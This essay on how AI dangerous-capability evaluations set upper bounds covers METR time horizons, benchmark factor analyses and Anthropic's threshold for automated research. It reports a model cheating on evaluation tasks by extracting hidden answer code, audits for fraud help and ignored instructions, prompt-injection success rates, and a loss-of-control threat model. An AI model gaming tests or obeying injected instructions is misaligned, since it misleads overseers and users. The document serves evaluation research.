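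Even so, this is much stronger evidence than a score for the released model. It measured part of the gap between what ordinary testing finds and what a determined user could achieve, and it described that user clearly enough for others to dispute the assumptions about them. It couldn't measure what people could do with the same files after several more years of progress in training methods.

### Margins for later improvements

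Evaluators can allow for such progress by keeping a margin between the test result and the danger threshold. The margin has to cover further training, better tools and larger computing budgets for as long as the conclusion is supposed to hold. It also has to cover statistical error, because a model with no successes in 60 runs might still have a true success rate of 4.9%.

Nobody has a reliable general figure for the margin. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose 14-fold, from 5% to 71%. A developer that expected a similar improvement and treated a 50% success rate as dangerous could accept a score of no more than about 3.5%. In other cases the gain may be small. Wallace and colleagues found that running many copies of their model and taking the most popular answer didn't improve its biology scores, whereas AISI found that larger computing budgets revealed much more of what recent models could do in cyber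 tests.

A developer can also express the margin in terms of future models. METR had found that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from models spreading on their own. METR later judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fell within this allowance, because its performance was on trend and OpenAI had not changed how it built the model in ways that mattered for these risks. With this type of margin, evaluators don't have to repeat the whole assessment for each small improvement, but they must keep checking that the improvements are still small.

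Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, describe mathematically how evaluators can miss a crossed threshold. They place tests in order of the danger each can detect, and use the most severe test that the model passes as the estimate of how dangerous it is. Let *y* be the model's true level of danger and *r*(*u*) the sensitivity of the tests at level *u*. The chance that the estimate is no higher than some level *x* is then

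exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *x* to *y*.

Suppose evaluators have no tests for levels 6 to 8. The integral over that range is zero, so the chance is 1, and a model at level 8 will seem to be at level 6 or below. A developer that set its danger threshold at 7 would wrongly believe the model was still below it. Bova and colleagues recommend investing in tests both near the current frontier and for more severe dangers. Their calculation assumes that danger lies on a single scale, so it can't account for a model that is dangerous in one respect and weak in another.

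### How saturation removed a limit

Saturation occurs when models pass most of a test, so that the test no longer limits what they might do. METR's measurements of "time horizon" show this happening. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR runs each model on a suite of software tasks, typically eight times per task, and fits a curve:

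*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the model's success rate, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the time horizon, and *β* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. To estimate *h*, METR needs tasks long enough that the model usually fails them. In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which narrowed the estimates for recent models (METR, 2026). But only five tasks took 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, and none took over 30.

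Claude Opus 4.6 soon reached the edge of this range. METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% upper limit of around 60 hours. That limit was at least twice the length of the longest task, so METR had to extrapolate the curve beyond its data to calculate it.

In March, METR (2026) examined how much its estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon depended on its own choices. Excluding publicly available tasks reduced the estimate from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR also recalculated it as if Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, which it hadn't, and the time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The perfect scores on short tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it fell to 50% success at a shorter task length. Most reasonable alternatives gave estimates inside the original range, and many gave lower ones. The main problem was having too few long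 tasks, which a better formula can't fix.

The next difficulty was cheating. In June METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
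| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The upper end of the middle range is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

Counting a cheat as a failure makes sense for measuring how well a model does the assigned work. It is less cautious for setting an upper limit, because a model that cheats might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting every cheat as a success is more cautious, but it gave a figure so far beyond the range METR trusts that it provided no useful limit.

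METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. It relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals. This judgement may be sound, but it is an inference from similar models rather than a limit based on Sol's failures.

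### Substitutes for fixed benchmarks

Some evaluators doubt that fixed benchmarks can still set upper limits on the abilities of the most capable models. In principle, evaluators could restore a limit by adding tasks that those models fail. But if two specialists each attempted 50 new 32-hour tasks, they would need a total of 3,200 hours just to establish how long the tasks take people. New models might also pass many of the tasks before the evaluators had finished.

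Kaur defends benchmarks for harms common enough to appear within a few hundred prompts. That defence is convincing where evaluators can list realistic prompts and score the answers reliably. It doesn't help with a capability such as automating months of research, where each trial is long and the evaluators have run out of tasks that the model fails.

Uplift studies include human contributions that automated tests leave out. But they take months, and developers may release a stronger model before a study ends. If participants used the model about as well as an attacker would, a small effect shows that the model would give an attacker little help. Evaluators would still need to add a margin before applying that result to the model's successor.

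Unsolved problems in mathematics or science avoid some weaknesses of fixed benchmarks. A model can't have memorised a solution that doesn't exist, and the supply of difficult problems is large. Evaluators can use each problem only until somebody publishes the answer, although they can test several models on it before then. More seriously, unsolved problems are likely to be harder than many harmful tasks. A bounding proxy must be no harder than the harms it covers, so a model could fail every unsolved problem and still be dangerous. Solving one would be good evidence of ability, so these problems are more useful for showing that a model has a capability than for showing that it lacks one.

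Expert judgement, such as Anthropic's survey of its own staff about Opus 4.6, can combine evidence that no single test covers. But the people who know a model best often work for its developer, which may bias them, and outside forecasters may know too little about it. Asking more people would not remove a bias or gap in knowledge that they all share.

Outside assessors could reduce both problems if developers gave them enough access. For its work on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received records of the model's reasoning, information about incidents inside OpenAI, and a version of the model without some of its safeguards. But OpenAI had to approve the published report. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, and it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Assessors also have limited capacity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*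 says that measurements may appear some time after a model's release, or not at all.

These substitutes can improve a judgement about risk, but none can provide a reassuring upper limit for a model that has the dangerous capability.

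## Whether AI capabilities rise together, and when a stronger model can stand for a weaker one

The ordering assumption is easiest to defend if AI capabilities rise in a fixed order, so that every model can do the proxy task before it can do anything in the hazard family. A fixed order among models would also let evaluators skip the expensive tests on a model that is weaker at everything than one they have shown is not dangerous.

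In June 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 had not reached the company's threshold for automated AI research, partly because the model did worse than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. Whether this reasoning is sound depends on how closely AI capabilities rise together.

### What a single ability would predict

Suppose a single number, *g*, measures a model's ability, and the model's chance of completing any task rises with *g*. Apart from luck, every benchmark would then rank models in the same order. A model with a higher *g* would do at least as well on every task, including untested ones, so it could safely stand in for a weaker one.

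A single ability would not be enough to put the tasks in order. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each benchmark it fits a curve showing the expected score of a model at each point on the scale. Some of these curves are steep and others shallow, so they can cross. In an invented example, let a model's chance of completing a task be

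*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*g* − *d*)))

where *d* is the ability at which models succeed half the time and *a* is the steepness of the curve. Give the proxy a *d* of 140 and an *a* of 0.3, and the harmful task a *d* of 150 and an *a* of 0.05. The proxy seems easier, because models reach 50% on it first. But a model with an ability of 130 completes the proxy 5% of the time and the harmful task 27% of the time. To be a bound, the proxy must be easier for every model that evaluators might test, including those that usually fail it.

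At the other extreme, each benchmark would measure a different ability, unrelated to the others. *AI Cartography* (2026) calls this the naive assumption behind many leaderboards. The evidence fits a single ability much better than it fits many unrelated ones.

### What factor analyses have found

Factor analysis is a way to look for a few hidden variables that would explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together. A related method, principal component analysis, finds the first component, which is the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation between test-takers. Psychologists have studied human intelligence this way since 1904. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), the first component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores.

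For AI models, the share is usually larger. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed a public leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026. The main sample was 96 configurations (each one model at one setting for how much it reasons) with scores on all 12 benchmarks. The benchmarks included academic questions, scientific coding and simulated professional work. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, and the first component accounted for 79.4% of the variation.

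Zhu tested how many components were real by comparing them with components from random data of the same shape. The first component had a size of 9.53, above the random-data cut-off of 1.79. The second had a size of 0.91, below its cut-off of 1.57, so by this test only the first was real.

Other analyses also found a large common factor, though their methods differ, so their percentages are not strictly comparable. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation in the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation across 12 tests. But a statistical model with only that factor fitted the data poorly, and some of the tests required a second, weaker factor.

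Some researchers have found several abilities. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study of 29 models that found three factors, for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension accounted for the largest share of the variation that the tests had in common, at 33%, and was correlated with the other two. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such disagreements mainly to changes in the models studied and to the use of benchmarks that are too few and too similar. The choice of benchmarks matters for hazards because factor analysis can't detect an ability that none of the benchmarks requires, and evaluators do not run the most harmful tasks.

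A bound also needs more than a large common factor. Zhu ran a second test on the four benchmarks that imitate paid work, predicting each one from the other eleven. The average of the other scores predicted 77% of the variation, and using three factors instead raised this to 81%. The gain was small but statistically clear, though it disappeared with a different family of prediction methods. So the benchmarks contain some structure that a single number doesn't capture, even though the test against random data found only one component.

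For comparing models in general, 77% is impressive, but the typical error in these predictions was about 0.47 standard deviations. If errors follow a bell curve, roughly one score in six will exceed its prediction by more than that. A developer that predicted a dangerous capability from a model's general ability would therefore sometimes underestimate it.

### Why scores rise together

Part of the common factor arises because newer models are generally better. A model from 2025 beats one from 2019 at almost everything, so any two benchmarks that include both will seem closely related. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, but warned that wide ranges of release dates tend to raise such correlations.

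Zhu adjusted for release date, which accounted for about half of the variation in the first factor. The adjustment lowered that factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks from 74.5% to 59.6%. This estimate is imprecise, since the 95% range for the drop is −5 to 33 percentage points. A developer comparing two models from the same month should therefore probably trust the general factor less than the headline figures suggest, though how much less is unclear.

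Krakauer suggests that the factor may be weakening. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those from September 2024 onwards, when companies began releasing models trained to reason at length. The later group had only four models, so the drop could easily be chance. Zhu's larger and more recent sample shows a strong general factor as late as mid-2026.

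Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations for the pattern. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, but customers want all of them, so developers improve each one separately. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

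The difference is crucial for a bounding proxy. In the deep world, nobody could make a model better at a harmful task without also making it better at the proxy. In the contingent world, an attacker could do so by retraining a model on the harmful task alone, and the correlations found in the models that companies have chosen to build might not hold for the retrained one.

There is some evidence for each world. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) found that, within each family of models, general capability rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. This is what the deep explanation predicts, though these models had not yet been trained to act as assistants. Epoch AI, however, found a second, weaker component in its data besides the general one. Models that scored high on it were good at carrying out multi-step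 tasks on a computer but poor at visual tasks and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, which is consistent with Anthropic's decision to concentrate on coding agents. Epoch AI considers this slight evidence for the contingent world, but notes that the component was only borderline significant.

Epoch AI proposes testing the explanations with a benchmark for an unusual skill that developers have not trained for. If the scores still followed general capability, that would favour the deep world. But outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't tell which skills are unusual for it.

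### Uneven profiles and specialised systems

Capabilities can rise together and still be at very different levels. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared models' 50% time horizons across several kinds of work. The leading models had horizons of 50 to more than 200 minutes in software, mathematics contests and scientific questions. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require using a computer by looking at the screen, so a model with a 100-minute horizon in software would have a horizon of only one to two and a half minutes on these tasks. METR cautions that individual benchmark results are noisy.

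An evaluator who had tested only visual computer use would have greatly underestimated the models' software skills. Testing software would have been the more cautious choice, but evaluators know this only because METR measured both. They can't assume that models are also better at software than in domains nobody has measured. METR expects time horizons on all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

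Specialised systems fit a single ranking of AI capability least well. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, was better than any human at Go and could do nothing else. Epoch AI points out that using chess to measure the time horizons of AI systems in the 1990s would have given absurd estimates. Neither AlphaGo nor the chess programs were dangerous, but they show that a system can be extremely strong at one thing and fail every general test.

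Biological design models are a more worrying case. Developers train them on data such as genetic or protein sequences to help design biological molecules. Such a model may be unable to answer an exam question in English, so a low score on general benchmarks would not be evidence that its biological skills are weak. For this reason or a similar one, METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are well behind the leaders, lets a developer rely on benchmarks that are easy to run only if its model has had no special training on chemical or biological data. It also says that biological design tools may need further tests and precautions.

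### METR's one-hour bound

In 2024 METR published an example protocol that tried to turn a general score into a limit on danger. It concerned AI systems that could carry out harmful projects on their own. METR sorted its tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person, with each level covering tasks about four times as long as the one before. Evaluators run the model on the tasks, calculate its average success rate at each level, and add up the seven rates to get *L*. They then convert *L* into a horizon in hours:

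*H* = 4^*L* / 60

A model that succeeds at everything in the first three levels and fails everything else has an *L* of 3 and a horizon of 64 minutes, the start of the fourth level.

METR did not feel able to defend a full set of danger thresholds. As a "very conservative" starting point, it suggested that a model with a time horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. This covered storing the model, using it, releasing it, and building a successor with up to four times the effective computing power. Leading models now have time horizons far above one hour, but the reasoning is still relevant to smaller models.

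The weakness of the score is that very different models can get the same total. The table compares two invented models.

| Level | Time the tasks take a person | Typical model | Uneven model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1–4 minutes | 100% | 60% |
| 1 | 4–15 minutes | 90% | 50% |
| 2 | 15–60 minutes | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 1–4 hours | 20% | 30% |
| 4 | 4–16 hours | 0% | 30% |
| 5 | 16–64 hours | 0% | 30% |
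| 6 | 64–256 hours | 0% | 30% |
| *L* | | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| *H* | | 0.7 hours | 0.7 hours |

Both models have horizons of about 42 minutes, well under the limit. The typical model can't do any task that takes a person more than four hours, but the uneven model completes 30% of month-long tasks. METR's example of such a task is a large cyber attack.

A fixed order of difficulty would help, but it would still leave the limit on success at month-long tasks well above zero. A horizon below one hour means that *L* is below about 2.95. If a model never does better on longer tasks than on shorter ones, its success rate on month-long tasks is at most a seventh of *L*, or 42%. If it also completes every task in the two easiest levels, the limit falls to 19%. Evaluators can bring the limit close to zero only by assuming that success falls steeply as tasks get longer.

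The protocol includes checks that would catch the uneven model. Evaluators are supposed to confirm that success approaches 100% as tasks get easier, but this model fails 40% of tasks that take a person a few minutes. METR also describes a model with a similarly flat profile, which completes 70% of tasks in the second level and 20% of month-long ones. METR tells evaluators to treat this profile as a red flag and assume that the total is misleading.

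Another check is to read the records of failed runs and find out why the model failed. Suppose the uneven model failed the short tasks because of a faulty tool. If repairing the tool raised the first three levels to 100%, *L* would rise from 2.7 to 4.2 and the horizon to 5.6 hours. The check that a few tasks don't dominate the score would probably miss this problem, because the month-long tasks contribute only 0.3 of the 2.7.

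These checks make the one-hour bound much more defensible, but they rely on judgement. METR asks whether the pattern of results is roughly what evaluators would expect, and sets no numerical limit on how flat a profile can be. The two hardest levels had only one or two tasks in total, so evaluators would have very little evidence about the part of the profile that matters most. If a check fails, they have no bound and must investigate further.

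METR acknowledged that a model could be very dangerous without reaching any of the protocol's thresholds, for instance if it were extraordinarily persuasive but bad at using computers. It still gave priority to these tests because it thought the first dangerous autonomous models would probably be quite general. The factor analyses support this expectation for the models that large companies release, but not for models that someone has built or retrained for a narrow purpose.

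### A stronger model as the proxy

A developer can also keep the tasks the same and compare models. Let *M* be a model that evaluators have already studied closely and *N* a new one. If

*p*(*N*,*h*) ≤ *p*(*M*,*h*) for every *h* in *F*,

then any limit the evaluators have established for *M* also applies to *N*. The family, the tasks and the threat model can all stay the same, and the developer needs only enough testing to show that *N* is weaker.

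Under METR's template, a developer can sometimes argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability by comparing its general capabilities with those of a model that has already been fully evaluated. To keep a series of small improvements from adding up unnoticed, the template also requires the developer to repeat the full evaluation for any model trained with at least four times the effective computing power of the last one it fully evaluated, and at least every six months in any case.

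Anthropic's argument about Sonnet 5 follows this form. Anthropic had decided that Mythos 5, its most capable model, did not cross the threshold for automated AI research. It had seen no sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it could credit to AI, and it did not think Mythos 5 was close to replacing its researchers. Anthropic then compared the models on five research tasks.

| Task | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 | Sonnet 5 |
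|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a low-level program | 372× | 431× | 285× |
| Forecasting (error, lower is better) | 4.78 | 4.51 | 5.80 |
| Speeding up the training of a language model | 51× | 70× | 26× |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot (score) | 24.7 | 29.6 | 19.9 |
| Writing a compiler (complex tests passed) | 70.4% | 85.3% | 76.1% |

Sonnet 5 trailed Mythos 5 on all five. Anthropic wrote that its analysis of Mythos 5 "bounds the case for Sonnet 5" and did not run a new survey of its staff. It could not have made the same argument with Opus 4.7 as the stronger model, because Sonnet 5 wrote a better compiler than Opus 4.7 did.

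Five results in the same direction are weak evidence by themselves. If the tasks were a random sample from the family, the evaluators could say with 95% confidence only that Sonnet 5 was better than Mythos 5 on fewer than 45% of tasks. The general factor strengthens the argument, because a model that is well behind on several benchmarks is usually behind on others, but the size of the gap matters. Suppose a model's general ability predicts its score on a new benchmark with the typical error that Zhu found, and that two models' errors are independent and follow a bell curve. A model half a standard deviation behind would then still score higher on about 23% of new benchmarks, compared with about 0.1% for a model two standard deviations behind.

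Mythos 5 had a very large lead over Sonnet 5 in some areas. In a test of exploiting flaws in Firefox, Mythos 5 produced a full working exploit in 221 of 250 trials, and Sonnet 5 produced none. Sonnet 5 is very unlikely to do better on a similar task that nobody has run. But in a simulated campaign to inflame political divisions, Mythos 5 completed 46.8% of the steps and Sonnet 5 completed 43.3%, so either model could do better on a slightly different campaign.

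The same test shows that the strongest model overall may not be the worst case for every harm. Opus 4.8 completed 55.1% of the steps in that scenario, and it also beat Mythos 5 in a second scenario about discouraging people from voting, by 73.3% to 67.1%. Each figure comes from only nine simulations, so the differences may be partly luck. Still, a developer that had judged Opus 4.8 safe on influence campaigns by treating Mythos 5 as the worst case, because it was stronger overall, would have chosen the wrong model.

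The order of the weaker models varied more. Sonnet 5 beat its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, on three of four cyber tests. On the fourth, reproducing known software flaws, it succeeded on 52.7% of tasks, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. In a test of finding and exploiting new flaws, Opus 4.8 made at least some progress on more programs than Sonnet 5 did, but Sonnet 5 got further on its two best targets. Progress on the best targets matters because an attacker may need only one.

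A comparison can also mislead if the weaker model was tested under worse conditions. On one long virology task, Sonnet 5 scored 0.79 and Opus 4.7 scored 0.82. Outside services had limited how many requests Sonnet 5 could make, so it could not complete some subtasks. Anthropic did not consider the difference in scores meaningful. But when a developer wants to show that a model is weaker, poor elicitation makes the argument look better, so evaluators need to work as hard to elicit the weaker model's capabilities as they did the stronger model's.

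For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic ran only automated tests on Sonnet 5. It left out sessions with expert testers and trials with human participants because the model did not advance the company's frontier. For help with novel weapons, it repeated its conclusion about Opus 4.8, since the two models had "comparable" capabilities. This argument is weaker than the one about AI research because a comparable model could be slightly better or slightly worse, as with similar chemicals in read-across. Anthropic also found Sonnet 5 inferior to Mythos 5 overall in its biological tests, which could support a bound, but only if Mythos 5 was below the level of concern.

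### Alignment and safeguards follow a different order

A less capable model can be more willing to do harm. Anthropic ran about 2,900 simulated investigations of each model it compared, in which another AI looked for bad behaviour such as helping with fraud or ignoring a user's instructions. Sonnet 5 behaved better than Sonnet 4.6 but somewhat worse than the more capable Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. Using the stronger models as the worst case would therefore have understated Sonnet 5's bad behaviour. Mythos 5 was not available for the comparison.

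Anthropic argued that Sonnet 5 did not significantly increase the risk from misaligned AI because it was much less capable than other models already on sale and its alignment did not seem significantly more concerning. Lower capability alone would not have been enough to support this conclusion, because a model that can do less damage might try to do it more often.

The models rank in yet another order on resistance to outside manipulation. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or document, hoping an AI agent will obey them. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded against each model when it reasoned before acting and had no extra safeguards.

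| Setting | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | 29.7% | 31.5% | 0.93% |
| Coding | 0.45% | 7.03% | 0.31% |
| Controlling a computer through its screen | 0.82% | 7.14% | 2.25% |

In the browser, attackers succeeded about 32 times as often against Mythos 5 as against Sonnet 5. When the models controlled a computer through its screen, attackers succeeded less often against Mythos 5 than against Sonnet 5. No ranking by general capability could have predicted this reversal. With Anthropic's safeguards on, none of the browser attacks worked against either model, so the comparison also depends on which safeguards the developer uses.

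Developers often give weaker models lighter safeguards and release them to more users. Anthropic set Sonnet 5's cyber safeguards at roughly the level it used for Opus 4.7 and 4.8, because Sonnet 5 was much less capable than Mythos 5. By default, its filters blocked requests to develop exploits but not requests to find vulnerabilities, which defenders also make. Anthropic also made Sonnet 5 generally available while Mythos 5 was withdrawn in response to a US export-control directive. A bound on what Mythos 5 can do may also hold for Sonnet 5, but a bound on the harm people do with Sonnet 5 would have to account for these differences in filters and access.

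## AI research as the stand-in for automated research in every field

Anthropic compared Sonnet 5 with Mythos 5 on five AI research or programming tasks to check a threshold that also covers research in many other fields. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines the threshold as AI systems that can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large teams of leading researchers in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power. The policy's examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself.

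### The threat and the argument

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic described how automated research could lead to catastrophe. An authoritarian government with a lead in AI might extend that lead to science and technology more broadly, gaining new powers to wage war and watch its citizens. AI systems with dangerous goals might exploit technology they had helped invent, and people could lose control of civilization. Automating AI research in particular could speed up AI progress so much that many other risks would arrive early. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how likely all this was, but their "best working guess" was that automated research is more likely than any other threat from AI to transform the world.

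Anthropic nevertheless rated the risk from its own models "very low", because it believed that Opus 4.6 was far from able to automate research in these fields. Its evidence came from AI research, which it used as a proxy for the other fields because it was "the domain we understand best". According to the policy, Anthropic also chose AI research because it "likely plays to AI systems' current strengths and is more tractable to assess" than other fields, and because automating it could by itself bring on the other threats very quickly.

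The argument depends on the assumption that any model able to automate research in one of these fields could also automate AI research. If so, a model that can't automate AI research can't automate research in the other fields.

Of Anthropic's reasons, only the claim about AI systems' current strengths supports this assumption, and the policy qualifies that claim with "likely" and gives no evidence for it. Understanding AI research well helps the company judge whether a model can do it, but doesn't show whether robotics research will be automated before or after AI research. The danger that automated AI research would bring on other threats is a good reason to worry if a model succeeds, but it doesn't make a failure reassuring, because the model might still succeed at weapons research.

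### Which field comes first

The claim has a plausible mechanism. AI research happens mostly on computers, so a model can write a program, run an experiment and read the result itself, whereas a robotics team has to build and repair machines and a biotechnology team has to wait for cells to grow. Developers also train their models heavily on programming.

By August 2026 Anthropic had gathered some evidence from other fields for its second risk report. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, one person the company interviewed estimated that AI had sped up robotics research by 10%. In biotechnology, language models had not yet shortened the development cycle much, partly because of physical bottlenecks and partly because laboratories had not reorganized their work around AI. Anthropic also looked at energy, semiconductors, weapons development, neurotechnology and nanotechnology, but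 it was mostly too early to see an effect. Anthropic's own research, by contrast, had become "significantly faster", according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

These reports fit the assumed order. For robotics, the gap is wide enough that a large error would not reverse it, since even a speed-up five times the estimate would be only 50%. But a single interviewee may not know what other laboratories are doing, and physical bottlenecks explain the order only in fields that have them.

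Mathematical research needs almost no expensive experiments. If a proof is written in a suitable formal language, a computer can quickly check every step. A model that finds a valid proof in only 1% of its attempts has a 95% chance of finding at least one in 300 independent attempts, and the checking program discards the failures without taking up a mathematician's time. A model with the same success rate in AI research might need hundreds of expensive training runs to find one idea that works. So a model could be less reliable at mathematics than at AI research and still advance mathematics faster.

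Thezvi expects AI to speed up other fields later than AI research, "except maybe for narrow domains like math". That exception doesn't worry him, because progress in mathematics would not easily feed back into itself. Mathematics is also not one of Anthropic's examples, and most theorems don't affect the balance of power. If AI began to produce important proofs while still failing at AI research, that would disprove the rule that AI research comes first, but would not by itself cross Anthropic's threshold.

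Cyberwarfare is a more serious test because Anthropic named it in February as one of the fields that AI might automate. Feedback is also quick, since an attacker can often tell within seconds whether an exploit works. OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at Critical for cybersecurity but only at High, the level below, for AI self-improvement. Anyone relying on AI research as the proxy would have expected self-improvement to reach Critical first. OpenAI did not design the two scales to be compared, and breaking into networks is not the same as automating all research on cyber weapons. But finding and exploiting unknown flaws, which is one way to reach Critical, is a large part of what researchers in the field do.

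Specialised systems can also transform part of a science without being able to do AI research. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the structures of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods, when no AI system could do an AI researcher's job. Anthropic's claim concerns only its own models, so AlphaFold is not a counterexample. But a general model can use specialised tools. Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 protein-folding predictors and other biological software for its computational biology tests, and the model became the first Claude to pass the lower threshold on all six tasks. It also beat the human expert baseline on BioMysteryBench, another test of computational biology.

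These results show that a model can outperform experts at some scientific work while its developer still believes it can't replace a junior AI researcher. Someone still has to do the laboratory work, though, so the results don't show that Opus 4.6 could automate biology.

### How the tests of Opus 4.6 ran out

Anthropic also needed to show that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. It asked an easier question, whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at the company. This was a sensible bound, since a model that can't do the most junior research job can't do all of them. To test this, Anthropic had built a suite of research tasks with targets based on expert solutions or estimates of how long a person would need.

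| Task | Target | Opus 4.6's best result | Estimated human time to reach the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a low-level program | 300× | 427× | 40 hours |
| Improving a weaker model's score on a text-based task | 0.9 | 0.975 | 8 hours |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4× | 34× | 4–8 hours |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot (score) | 12 | 21.99 | 4 hours |
| Forecasting, hard version (error, lower is better) | 5.3 | 5.86 | Not given |
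| Writing a compiler (complex tests passed) | 90% | 65.8% | 40 hours |

Opus 4.6 missed only the last two targets. It achieved the 427× result with experimental supporting software and 190× with Anthropic's standard setup. Anthropic took the difference as a sign that its tools were partly limiting the model's performance.

None of the listed times exceeds a working week. If the model had failed most of these tasks, it would have been hard to imagine it replacing a researcher. Because it succeeded, Anthropic could no longer use the suite to rule out that the model could run a project lasting months, though the results did not show that it could. Anthropic decided to stop using the suite. On the company's other suite of research tasks, the model had also just passed the score below which Anthropic could rule out that it had reached the threshold.

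The main remaining evidence was a survey in which 16 members of Anthropic's technical staff judged whether better tools and supporting software could let Opus 4.6 replace an entry-level researcher within three months. At first, 11 thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Some of those last five had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with that view, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

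Anthropic staff said the model could not manage a loosely defined project for a week and did not understand the company's priorities well enough to make trade-offs. Several thought it had enough "raw power" for the job but lacked the context and tools. Anthropic called its case that the model had not reached the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model".

### METR's review of the evidence

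For METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR information the public did not have: the survey questions, summaries of Anthropic's conversations with the five employees, some results from its monitoring of the pace of research, and an internal review of the report.

METR thought Anthropic was probably right to treat AI research as an early proxy, but wanted an explicit argument. Anthropic could have compared models with human experts in several fields, run trials to measure how much models help in each, or asked experts who had tried to automate their own work. If models were very bad at a field, simple benchmarks might have been enough. METR did not investigate the assumption deeply because it lacked expertise in fields such as cybersecurity and biological weapons. Its agreement that the risk was very low is therefore not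 an independent check of that assumption.

METR had several objections to the survey. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%. The introduction told staff that Anthropic would use their answers to rule a higher risk level in or out, and the table containing the key question was about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording could have encouraged staff to understate what the model could do.

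Anthropic had also followed up only with the employees whose answers implied more risk. METR, which had read only summaries, saw no sign that the company had pressed them hard. Even without pressure, the procedure could correct only mistakes that overstated the risk, because nobody asked the other 11 employees whether they had misunderstood the question.

One of the five never directly said that the model fell short, and METR criticised Anthropic for counting this as a no. The accurate count after the follow-up was 15 people who put the chance below 50% and one who did not answer directly.

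Even a better-worded survey of 16 employees would have been weak evidence. If all 16 had been chosen at random and had agreed, up to 17% of the staff could still have disagreed, at 95% confidence. After its own trials with software developers, METR also doubted that people judge AI's effect on their work accurately, and it was especially sceptical of their estimates of what a new model could do with better tools.

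METR's other main objection was that AI could speed up research enormously without automating all of it. Let *f* be the share of the work that AI takes over and *k* the number of times faster it does that work. If people do the rest at their old pace and each part has to wait for the one before, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*k*).

If AI does 90% of the work almost instantly and people do the rest, research goes nearly ten times as fast. In METR's example, AI runs and analyses all the experiments while humans choose the overall direction. Anthropic could truthfully say that such a system had not fully automated AI research, but Anthropic's threshold also covers dramatic acceleration. So even within AI research, a model could cross the threshold without automating everything.

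METR accepted the report's low-risk conclusion partly because of its own tests and because Opus 4.6 had been publicly available for months without any credible account of it substantially automating a dangerous field. METR says it would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information without this evidence from outside the report.

The lack of such reports is useful evidence because it covers every field directly and does not depend on AI research being automated first. But this evidence accumulates only after release, so Anthropic could not have used it when deciding whether to release the model. It is also weak evidence about secret work, because a government that had automated part of its weapons research would be unlikely to announce it.

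### From replacing researchers to doubling their pace

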